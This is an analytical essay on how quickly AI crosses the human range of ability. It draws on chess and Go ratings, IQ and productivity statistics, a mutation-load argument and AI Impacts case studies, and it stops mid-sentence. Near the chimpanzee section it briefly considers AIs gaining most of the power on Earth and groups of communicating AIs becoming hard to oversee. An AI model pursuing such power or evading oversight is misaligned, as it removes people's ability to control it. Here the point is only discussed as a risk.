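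The engine's rating is the weak part of this comparison. Pohl warns that engines have no human or "realistic" Elo numbers now that they are so far beyond people. He chose to fix Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the previous version, Stockfish 18, at 3829 in one chess variant and 4093 in another, while Pohl rates it at 3875 in the standard game. These ratings would put the best engines 1,000 to 1,300 points above Carlsen. The true gap could lie outside that span, since top players and top engines seldom meet in rated games, but it would have to exceed 2,000 points to be larger than the human range.

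The rules of chess also affect how far above the champion a player can be rated. Two very strong players mostly draw, and draws pull ratings together. Pohl starts his games from openings chosen to prevent draws, yet 63% of the games were still drawn. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an engine that never made a mistake might gain few points over Stockfish. Physics or engineering may have no such limit, so the small gap above Carlsen is weak evidence that intelligence can't go far beyond Einstein's.

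The Elo scale also does not reach far enough down to test the claim that the human range is narrow compared with the distance AI covers before reaching it. Mice and chimpanzees cannot play chess, so they have no ratings. Chess does show that people who share one brain design can be 2,000 points apart in results, a distance that took chess programs decades to cover.

### Whether there is a single line

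General intelligence has no equivalent of the chess result, and some philosophers doubt that it forms a scale at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. To turn this into one number, someone would have to sort all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, score the system on each and combine the scores. Each step involves a choice, so equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

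Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, but it is still an animal that must find food and a mate. AI has a different architecture, no evolutionary history and goals that its makers gave it. The two writers expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, and never to pass through a phase in which its abilities as a whole resemble a human's. Other writers call this a jagged profile, in which an AI is better than the best humans at some tasks and worse than ordinary humans at others.

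The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, makes a milder objection. Even if intelligence can be placed on a single line, an AI can pass the human point with a different mix of abilities from ours, just as hikers can pass the three-quarter mark on a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the mountain of intelligence has no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark.

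*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) similarly objects that Bostrom's book uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom's equation for the rate of improvement requires the second sense, but he relies on the first when he argues that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI because that is one of the many tasks humans do. A reader replied that an AI could improve itself along several dimensions at once. This seems right as a defence of rapid growth, but it doesn't support the idea of a single human range, because each dimension has its own range with its own width.

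The objection matters less at the extremes of the scale than in the middle. If one system is better than another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. An AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field is therefore superintelligent by almost any formula, and an AI that is worse than a small child at everything is below human level by any formula. The choice of formula matters when a system is ahead in some abilities and behind in others, as an AI with a jagged profile is throughout its passage through the human range.

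### Three abilities, several crossing times

In a hypothetical case, the weakest person scores 0 and the strongest scores 100 in each of three abilities, and AI gains 25 points a year in all three, even below 0 and above 100. AI takes four years to cross the human range in each ability, but it starts crossing at a different time in each.

| Ability | AI matches the weakest person | AI matches the strongest person |
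|---|---|---|
| Calculation | year 0 | year 4 |
| Writing | year 10 | year 14 |
| Managing a project | year 20 | year 24 |

If the crossing starts in year 0, when AI first enters the human range in any ability, it takes 4 years measured by the first ability to reach the top, 14 years by the average, and 24 years by the last ability. If it starts only when AI has at least matched the weakest person in all three abilities, it starts in year 20 and the whole crossing takes 4 years.

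In year 14, AI's average score is 100, the same as that of a person who is the best in the world at all three abilities. But its individual scores are 350 for calculation, 100 for writing and −150 for managing a project, a combination no person has. It is still far worse at managing a project than the weakest human manager.

Most real tests have a lowest and a highest possible score, and this changes the average again. If no ability can score below 0 or above 100, the average climbs to 33 by year 4, stays there until year 10, climbs to 67 by year 14, stays there until year 20 and reaches 100 in year 24. On this average, the AI takes 24 years to pass through the human range, including two six-year pauses, compared with four years (from year 10 to year 14) on the uncapped average. The limits on scores cause both the pauses and the slower pace, since the AI improves at the same rate in both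 cases.

Which of these figures matters depends on the purpose. A firm that sells calculations will be affected in year 0. AI can't do a job that requires all three abilities until about year 20, but within four years it does that job better than anyone. People who judged AI only by whether it could do that job would see it pass suddenly through the human range, even though it had first entered that range two decades earlier.

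### The general factor

Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that the loss from using a single number depends on how weakly abilities are correlated. Among people the correlations are fairly strong. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and a century of mental testing has confirmed the pattern. Psychologists explain it statistically with a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every score:

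score on a test = loading × g + whatever is specific to that test

When scores are measured in standard deviations, the square of a test's loading on *g* is the share of its variation that *g* accounts for. If two tests each have a loading of 0.7, *g* accounts for 49% of the variation in each, and their correlation is 0.49. In large collections of tests given to people, *g* commonly accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. Researchers have found a similar, often stronger, pattern among language models, because a model with more computing power and better training tends to do better on most tests.

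There is good reason to think a single number for intelligence need not be arbitrary. Someone who knows how a person or a model did on ten varied tests can predict the result of an eleventh much better than chance. People who weigh the tests differently will also mostly agree about which of two people, or which of two models, scores higher overall.

The general factor, however, does not supply the missing distances. Psychologists calculate it from differences among the people they tested, so a score on *g*, like an IQ score, gives a person's place in that group and does not measure how far away a chimpanzee is. The factor found among people may also differ from the one found among models. For example, people who calculate quickly tend to have large vocabularies, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than all of them and has no vocabulary.

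A strong general factor among models also doesn't make the jagged profile disappear. In the invented case above, AI gains 25 points a year in each of calculation, writing and managing a project. If researchers tested a new version every year, without limits on the scores, the three abilities would correlate perfectly across versions, and a single factor would account for all the variation. But the dates at which AI overtook the best human calculator and the best human manager would still be twenty years apart. Correlations don't reflect these gaps, so researchers can find them only by giving people and models the same tasks and placing both on common axes.

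## How much people differ, and what this shows about building smarter machines

Human brains are nearly identical in anatomy, yet some people achieve many times as much as others. Yudkowsky and Bostrom rely on the similarity in anatomy, while their critics rely on the differences in achievement. Since at least the 1930s, researchers have measured how much people differ, and their results depend heavily on what they counted.

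### Wechsler's small ratios

David Wechsler, an American psychologist who later devised the IQ tests that carry his name, tried to measure the whole range in a book published in 1935. He searched about ninety studies, with samples of roughly 200 people up to 96,239 American soldiers. For each trait he ranked people from lowest to highest, took the 2nd and the 999th in every 1,000, and divided the higher figure by the lower. Leaving out the very first and last was meant to keep freak cases from distorting the result. William Stephenson's review of *The Range of Human Capacities* lists some of the ratios:

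| Trait | 999th person ÷ 2nd person |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning, on a substitution test | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they imagine. He argued that even a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to a vast difference in what they produce.

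Stephenson accepted the ratios for physical traits but doubted them for mental ones. He noticed that they grow as the trait becomes more complex, and gave as a counterexample an intelligence test that about 400 students a year took for entry to University College London. By Wechsler's method, the low and high scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. The clever students answered hundreds of short questions in two hours, while the slowest ran out of time on nearly every one. Stephenson thought a wider range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds, and that the ratio depended entirely on the unit of amount.

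The ratio for IQ shows why Wechsler was right to worry about units. On a modern test, scores of 60 and 138 have a ratio of 2.30. If test makers had set the average at 200 instead of 100, the same two people would score 160 and 238, and the ratio would fall to 1.49. Height has a true zero and IQ does not, so only the ratio for height is meaningful. Wechsler thought of capacity as something like volume, such as that of a skull or a pair of lungs. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, disagrees with what Wechsler concluded from this about intelligence.

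### Scientists, workers and stars

Counting what people produce avoids the problem of the missing zero, because someone who writes no papers has produced none. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, William Shockley (1957) counted scientists' publications and found that some scientists created new science at least fifty times as fast as others. Even within one laboratory, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. By comparison, AI Impacts estimates that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

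Most jobs show nothing like this. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, expressed the standard deviation of workers' output as a percentage of the average worker's output. They corrected for measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are, and for the selection of workers into jobs, which makes them look more alike. The last column below uses their percentages to compare a worker one standard deviation above average with one a standard deviation below.

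| Complexity of the job | Standard deviation, as a share of average output | Better worker ÷ worse worker |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 |
| High | 48% | 2.8 |

The spread was considerably larger in sales jobs. As with Wechsler's ratios, people differ more when the work demands more thought.

These comparisons involve people near the average. How far the best people exceed everyone else depends on the shape of the distribution. If output in complex jobs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 48%, the top 1% of workers would produce about 2.3% of the total. About one worker in fifty would also have negative output, so the bell curve cannot be quite right for such jobs.

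*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) compared how well two curves fitted the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, divided into 198 samples. One was a bell curve and the other was a power law, in which most people fall below the average and a few are very far above it. The power law fitted better in 186 samples. The largest study covered 490,185 researchers who had published in the five leading journals of their fields between 2000 and mid-2009. The top 1% wrote 10% of the articles and the top 5% wrote 26%. A bell curve predicted that about 35 of the 25,006 researchers in agriculture would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. It predicted that 5 of 3,313 Grammy nominees would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

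O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only two shapes, so the power law's better fit than the bell curve doesn't make it correct. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013), in *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality*, suspect that the extreme skew came from the choice of measures. They argue that a fair test must include the full range of performers and of performance, and must compare people in similar jobs. Counting articles in a field's top five journals fails the first two requirements, because everyone in the sample had published at least one such article and researchers got no credit for solid work in lesser journals. Adding all the researchers with no such articles would make the stars stand out more, but counting ordinary work might make them stand out less.

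The forum review *How much does performance differ between people?* found the same variation between fields. In areas such as scientific citations, income, media sales and the value of start-ups, the top 1% account for from 4% to more than 80% of the total.

The Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada, shows that hard questions widen the range of scores. In one year that AI Impacts cites, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. All the entrants were good enough at mathematics to enter, so most of the population would presumably have scored zero too. Easier questions would have revealed differences among the entrants who scored zero and brought their scores closer to the winner's.

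### Training and luck

None of these figures measures ability alone. Luck is the easier part to check, at least in its simplest form. If all 25,006 agricultural researchers had the same steady chance of publishing, and averaged the 1.91 articles each that they actually did, about 0.1 of them would be expected to have ten or more. The real number was 460. Independent luck therefore explains almost none of the highest publication counts.

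Luck that builds on itself could explain much more. A researcher whose first article happens to do well may get a better post, more money and more students, and so write more articles. Article counts also differ for many other reasons. A senior scientist who runs a large team may sign all its papers, and someone who started work in 2008 had little time to publish before the count ended. Hunter and colleagues removed some short-term luck by correcting for measurement error, but the review of performance differences deliberately included results that depended partly on things outside the performer's control.

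Training matters too. Putnam entrants can practise on old papers, and card sorters improve as they go. A reader of *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gave the extreme example of Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. An ordinary adult does enormously better than a newborn, who cannot yet tell the shapes apart, even though the newborn's brain may well be the better hardware. The reader thought Einstein's advantage over the ordinary adult was similar, in that he had a few more layers of learned concepts that let him see at once what others must work out.

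AI Impacts says it does not know how much of the spread comes from general cognitive ability and how much from learning, character or a mix of unrelated skills. It also suspects that training accounts for less of the range in general intelligence than in board games. People's results differ widely wherever the work is hard, but it is much less clear that their underlying abilities differ as widely, because small advantages multiply over many steps, as in the fifty-step proof.

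### Broken parts

Even a perfect measurement of how much people differ would not show how hard it is to build something smarter. Grace's group at AI Impacts explains why with an argument from genetics. Children are born with new mutations that neither parent carried, and some of these harm the brain. Natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, because it works through their carriers having fewer children, and new ones arise in the meantime. The number in the population settles at the level where harmful mutations are removed as fast as they arise. People then differ in intelligence partly because they carry different numbers of them.

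A textbook model from population genetics makes this more exact. If each person receives an average of U new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of children by a fraction s, the average person ends up carrying

n = U/s

harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of √n. Suppose there is one new mutation per person and each costs 1% of the carrier's expected children. The average person then carries 100, and the standard deviation is 10. If every mutation takes one point off some measure of mental ability, people will differ by a standard deviation of ten points from this cause alone.

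The formula has no term for how hard it would be to improve the brain's design. People would differ by the same ten points whether one simple change could double human intelligence or no change could raise it at all. AI Impacts compares this to a machine, which often gets worse when a random piece is broken. That doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random piece would improve it. Brain-dead people often have brain architecture much like everyone else's, but nobody concludes that an AI at the level of a dead human is nearly at the level of a living one.

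This is why Grace suggests that the smartest people are better-made copies of a common design. If she is right, a machine as capable as the village idiot has a different design from the human one, with its own faults. Engineers may need many new ideas to improve it, rather than the few repairs that a damaged Einstein would need. Removing a software bug can bring a quick gain, but only up to what the design could already do.

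The argument weakens the link between similar brains and low development effort, but it does not show that the effort is high. It also suggests that intelligence could far exceed Einstein's. In the example, a person with none of the 100 harmful mutations would score ten standard deviations above average, far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Alexander's essay cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu in which genetic engineering, taken to its limit, produces people a hundred standard deviations above average. Both figures assume that small genetic effects keep adding up far outside the observed range, so neither number deserves much trust.

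Alexander usually likes explanations based on harmful mutations, but thinks this one leaves too much out. It explains why people differ, but not why they differ so much compared with the distance from a mouse to an ordinary person, which still seems immeasurably greater. Grace's argument can partly answer this objection. A single broken part can stop a car completely, so there is no reason to expect damaged copies of a good design to perform almost as well as the best one. But the argument doesn't let us predict how large the spread should be.

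AI Impacts describes some evidence that would be more informative. If new improvements to the brain's architecture were now making people smarter quickly, such improvements would presumably be easy to find. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, giving machines more resources would probably have a large effect too.

### Einstein and small changes

The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same differences between people. In 1905, while working full-time in the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained the jittering of small particles in a liquid, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². The post argues that he was only somewhat better than the other leading physicists at seeing deep connections. Because he accomplished so much more than they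 did, the post concludes that around his level a small gain in intelligence brings a large gain in what one can do.

The post then attributes the small gain to what it calls hyperparameters, a machine-learning term for settings that engineers choose before training starts, such as the size of a network. Einstein's brain differed from an ordinary physics professor's in these settings and did not need three times the training. In the post's hypothetical example, a great professor is 5.4 standard deviations above average and Einstein is 6.4 above (about one person in 30 million and one in 13 billion on a bell curve). Doubling the computing power used to train an AI seems a bigger change than this, yet according to the post, it probably would not turn an AI built like today's language models from a great professor into an Einstein. So either ability rises very steeply near genius level, or human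 brains gain more from small changes than current AI does. In both cases, some AI design might jump from professor to supergenius after a minor adjustment, even without improving itself.

The first half of this matches Wechsler's view that a slight edge in capacity makes a genius. The second half conflicts with the mutation argument. If Einstein was unusual mainly because so little had gone wrong with his brain, his existence is not evidence that small changes can improve a design that works as intended. The post raises a similar possibility, that the basic human brain is already as capable as Einstein's but evolution added restraints because unusually reflective people had fewer children. Einstein would then be someone who happened to have few of these restraints. The post calls this plausible but says it is still surprising that he was so far ahead of the runners-up, who must also have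 had few restraints.

A commenter offers a simpler version. Ancestral life rarely rewarded abstract physics, so evolution never tuned most people for it, although small changes would have been enough. Einstein happened to be tuned for physics and John von Neumann for mathematics. Von Neumann is said to have envied Einstein's physical intuition, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill. This fits separate tuning better than a single threshold of genius. AI developers already tune their systems for abstract reasoning, so they have probably made many of the small changes that separate Einstein from other people and cannot gain from them again.

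Another commenter objects that Einstein's results exaggerate his lead. The first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, and a physicist who would have made it a year later gets none, so a small advantage looks enormous, but only at the frontier. The post's answer is that Einstein was far more than a year ahead. He proposed light quanta in 1905, and most physicists rejected the idea until experiments published in 1923 supported it. But their slowness to accept an unfashionable idea may reflect differences in boldness or creativity as much as in intelligence, as a third commenter suggests.

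Einstein is decent evidence that a small edge in ability can transform results, but much weaker evidence that AI developers will stumble on such an edge, because a small change can be hard to find. A person 6.4 standard deviations above average appears once in many billions of births. Even if only minor differences in the brain separate that person from a professor, the right combination arose only among an immense number of others. Engineers can search more cleverly than evolution does, but they can't infer how long the search will take from the size of the final change.

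### Similar brains, different results

Alexander's essay considers several other explanations for why similar brains perform so differently. One is that brains evolved for purposes other than tasks such as arithmetic. The brain solves difficult equations in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game. It performs only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is.

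A weak chess player may be in the same position, using a powerful brain to imitate a chess computer badly. A strong player has found a way to use more of the brain's power, and some masters report simply seeing patterns on the board. Children who can multiply ten-digit numbers would be another example. On this theory, the human range is wide in chess and mathematics because people differ in how much of their brains' power they can apply to them, and a beginner's play is close to the worst possible.

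The theory implies that people should be much more alike at tasks for which the brain did evolve, such as recognizing objects and moving among them. Alexander thought driving was such a task, but it didn't fit the theory. His impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time at a level above the worst human drivers and below the best, which suggested that people differ widely at driving too. He thought the cars were surely superhuman in some respects, such as reflexes, and poor in others, such as coping with ice or animals on the road, but he still found it surprising that such mixtures so often averaged out within the human range.

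His boldest suggestion is that people differ enormously in intelligence, because humans stand so far above all other animals. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Harmful mutations could then leave someone far below Einstein but still far above a chimpanzee. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept the same pace, it would reach the village idiot's after twelve and a half years and Einstein's after fifty, so it would spend three-quarters of that time within the human range.

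He offers whales as a precedent. Most of the variation in size among animals is variation among whales. Two subspecies of blue whale, one in the Indian Ocean and one in the Atlantic, differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do. Once great size was useful and possible in some environment, evolution could produce animals so large that the differences among them exceeded those among all other animals. Perhaps most of the variation in intelligence is likewise variation among humans.

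The comparison works only if we subtract the weights. If we divide them, the elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as the bacterium, while one blue whale is perhaps twice as heavy as the other. The brain-size figures for mice, chimpanzees and people raised the same problem, and the whale example doesn't solve it. But the example does show that a range can be narrow in proportion and huge in absolute terms, so large differences among people are not absurd.

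Alexander looked to brain volumes for evidence that the range of human intelligence is wide. In a sample of 46 men, the largest brain measured 1,500 cubic centimetres and the smallest 1,050, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample was 550 to 775 larger. He thought brain size might even understate the differences in intelligence, since most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller. But brain volume explains so little of the variation in IQ that these measurements are hardly evidence, and Alexander called brain volume a very weak proxy. He accepted the wide range mainly because he could think of no other explanation for how long machines had taken to cross it.

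Alexander also saw that AI could cross the human range quickly even if that range is wide. If evolution raised intelligence so far above the chimpanzee's in only a few million years, intelligence must be easy to scale up once it reaches a certain level. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, the human range would be wider but recalcitrance within it much lower, and the two effects might cancel out. Alexander noted that AI had not been this easy to scale up as of 2017, since better chess programs and self-driving cars had each taken a great deal of work.

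### What separates people from chimpanzees

All these arguments use the gap between chimpanzees and people as a yardstick. Bostrom does so most openly when he says that minor changes to an ape's brain led from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles. But building a missile takes the work of many people. *How Smart Are Humans?* proposes that humans may be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, and that most of the remaining difference comes from language, which lets people exchange complicated ideas and build on what earlier generations learned. The post suggests that orangutans with language might, over time, outcompete humans without it.

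History gives this some support. Anatomically modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before any of them farmed, and longer before any wrote. Their brains were about as large as ours, so most of the progress from branches to missiles came from accumulated knowledge. The post also points out that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people.

Evidence about individuals without language is much weaker. The post mentions "feral" children who grew up among animals and seemed no better than animals at solving problems, but a reader notes that few such stories are well documented. The best-known related case is Genie, a girl who spent her first thirteen years in isolation and never acquired a first language. Some researchers guessed that she was born with average intelligence, but at fourteen her mental age was between five and eight. Her case cannot show the effect of lacking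 language alone, because she had also suffered severe abuse and had almost no mental stimulation.

The strongest reply is that learning from a culture takes a particular kind of brain. Another reader points out that people can learn physics with the right training, while no training teaches an animal most of what people can do. Kanzi, the bonobo in Bostrom's talk, grew up among researchers and learned 200 symbols. An ordinary child learns thousands of words and can then read what other people discovered. So the difference between human and bonobo brains still matters, but a modest difference may have been enough to let knowledge start accumulating, which then produced the rest of the gap in ability.

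This makes the gap between chimpanzees and modern people a poor measure of individual intelligence, and it is unfair to compare it with the range among humans. That gap includes the inventions of thousands of generations. Einstein and the village idiot both inherited those inventions, so they add much less to the gap between the two men. Without the inheritance, the difference between the two men no longer looks so tiny beside the difference between chimpanzees and people.

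The post infers that AI may become much more intelligent than people without becoming incomprehensibly so ("AI geniuses, but not AI gods"), because acquiring language was a single step, and a mind that already has language cannot gain as much from taking that step again. Readers answered that human language is a slow and unreliable way to pass on knowledge. A teacher may spend years trying to make a student an expert and often fails, but anyone can copy an AI, with everything it has learned, almost at once. One reader argued that humans must have only a primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, because they took over the world as soon as they had just enough of it to do so.

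The post's author agreed that copying and speed would give unchecked AIs most of the power on Earth, but thought the source of that power still mattered. Developers could keep many AIs of roughly human ability from communicating freely and still get useful work out of them, which would be impossible with one overwhelmingly intelligent mind. The reader replied that a large group of AIs which together outthink any group of people would be just as hard to oversee. Both can be right, because the author is describing AIs that are kept apart and the reader is describing AIs that work together. Letting the AIs share more of what they learn makes them more useful but also harder to control.

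## How long AI took to pass from beginner to champion in games and image recognition

In some abilities, AI has already gone from the bottom of the human range to the top. These cases are more direct evidence than differences between people, which are a poor guide to how hard it is to build a smarter machine. Between 2018 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts published six case studies of this kind.

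| Ability | First attempt to bottom of range | Bottom to top of range | Where the range starts and ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) | beginner to highest-rated human |
| Go | 0 to 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | beginner to top-ranked human |
| English draughts | about 5 years | about 38 years (1956–1994) | beginner to world champion |
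| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 20 years (1998–2018) | recent learner to strong professional |
| ImageNet image classification | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | untrained to trained person |
| Diabetic retinopathy (finding eye disease in photographs) | unknown | 20 years (1996–2016) | just below the average eye specialist to about equal |

Image classification is the only one of the six cases that clearly fits Yudkowsky's line: AI took a long time to reach beginner level, then quickly passed the best humans. Chess programs played at beginner level from the start but took half a century to pass the champion.

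The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers write a game's rules into the program. Even the first program written for a game plays legal moves, so a machine with none of a mouse's abilities can start at the level of a human beginner.

### Chess from 1957 to 2020

The first complete chess program dates from 1957. The roboticist Hans Moravec rated a machine from that year, probably the same one, at about 800 Elo, which is a beginner's level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses his estimate as its starting point, although he gave no source for it. Other estimates for the 1950s and 1960s range from 800 to 1200.

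Several grandmasters had lost games to computers by 1989, according to *Just how good are modern chess computers*. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* dates the match victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to 11 May 1997. But winning one short match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore ends the crossing of the human range in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. The human record at the time was Kasparov's 2851. By this measure the crossing took 49 years, or 40 if it ended with Deep Blue's win.

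Between 1957 and 2006, the rating of the best chess machine rose by about 2,100 points, or 43 a year. If that rise was steady, machines reached an average player's rating of 1500 in about 1973 and a professional's rating of 2200 in about 1990. From 2006 to July 2020, the best machine rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or 47 points a year, so machines moved past the best humans at almost the same pace as they had approached them.

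These are averages over long periods, and an error in the 1957 estimate would change the first one. If the early program's true rating was 1200, the rate up to 2006 was only 35 points a year. The record is better for later years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the largest jump in the Swedish list's year-end ratings came in 2008 and equaled four years of ordinary progress. The jump came partly from new hardware in the contest.

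### Softer dates in draughts and StarCraft

The start and end dates are less certain in the other games. Christopher Strachey ran the first draughts program in 1951, and Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a better one on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives 1956 as the probable date for beginner level, partly because the demonstration is said to have raised IBM's share price by fifteen points. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, although he did not win that title until four years later.

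In draughts, AI finished crossing the human range in 1994, when the program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer, so Chinook was close to the best human but had not shown that it was better. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Programs therefore had little room to improve on the best human draughts players, unlike in chess, where engines are still getting stronger.

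*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) covers a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Its evidence about beginners comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought it had been possible since 1998 to write one that could beat a recent learner. The end point is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. But AlphaStar played StarCraft II, while the evidence about beginners is from the original game. Komincz was about thirteenth in that year's championship standings, so the label "superhuman" in Korzekwa's table is too strong.

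Many observers thought AlphaStar had won through speed and accuracy that no person could match, and Korzekwa (2019) mostly agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. DeepMind later limited the program to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. This version outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, so the very best humans still ranked above it.

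### Two tasks that use images

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, a program made five guesses from 1,000 categories for each picture and was marked correct if any of them was right. People rarely do this for fun, so there are no champions to compare with. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) used the median score of five people, including friends of the staff, as its untrained level, which was 81% correct. Its trained level came from one person who practised on hundreds of images and then made errors on 5.1% of a sample of 1,500.

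According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team in the contest mislabelled at least a quarter of the images in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, cut the error rate to about 16% and passed the level of an untrained person in one step. Another network reached 4.5% in 2015. On a sample of only 1,500 images, its lead over the trained person was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

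Other choices of end points give similar results. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* starts at about twice the trained person's error rate, which programs reached in 2013, and ends at half that person's rate, which they reached four years later, in 2017. The finding that AI crossed the range quickly is therefore fairly solid, but the range may be narrow because the trained person had mostly just learned more labels. Many human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or not knowing that a category existed.

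Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compared programs with eye specialists at detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The comparison covers only the upper part of the human range. It uses sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that a grader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes that a grader clears.

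| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 eye specialists | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

Johnson estimates that AI took about ten years to cross the human range, but the dates are twenty years apart. The first program was already more sensitive than the average specialist, though it raised many more false alarms. These figures also come from different sets of patients. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a fairer test, in which seven programs graded the same 311,604 images from American veterans. They caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders, so a program that matches specialists in one study may still fall short in ordinary clinics.

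### Why Go looked sudden

Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur and professional dan grades. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs were better than beginners by 1987. This date rests on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki, since early programs seldom played in human tournaments and had no ratings. Programs may have passed beginners earlier, so going from beginner to champion took over 30 years and could have taken up to 49.

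Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, which people had thought was at least a decade away (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Five months later a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world.

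Part of the surprise came from watching only wins against professionals. By the Elo formula, a program rated 1,200 points below a professional should score about 0.1% against them. Gaining 400 points raises this to 1%, another 400 to 9%, and another 400 to 50%. Someone who counted only wins would see almost no progress over the first 800 points, then see the program catch up over the last 400.

Progress did speed up as well. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, at roughly 1,900 on DeepMind's rating scale. On the same scale, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rates the version that beat Fan Hui at 3,144 and the one that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, had a rating of 4,858. AlphaGo therefore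 gained about 1,700 points in fifteen months. At the pace of chess programs, this would have taken 40 years, although the comparison is rough because draws compress chess ratings.

AlphaGo's main techniques already existed. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces two of them, learning by self-play and using a neural network to narrow the choice of moves, to Go research in the late 1990s. But nobody had put nearly as much design work or computing power into such a system before. That increase fits Bostrom's expectation that effort will rise as success comes within reach.

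Go can therefore support either side. AI took about three decades to get from beginner to strong amateur, then about two years to pass every stronger player. Programs beat the best professional less than two years after they first beat professionals.

### Hours of training and decades of research

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, appeared to improve even faster than Go programs had in the previous two years. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were good and who would win. A search then explored possible continuations and usually found better moves than the network's first choices. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

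Silver and colleagues describe how its play changed during training:

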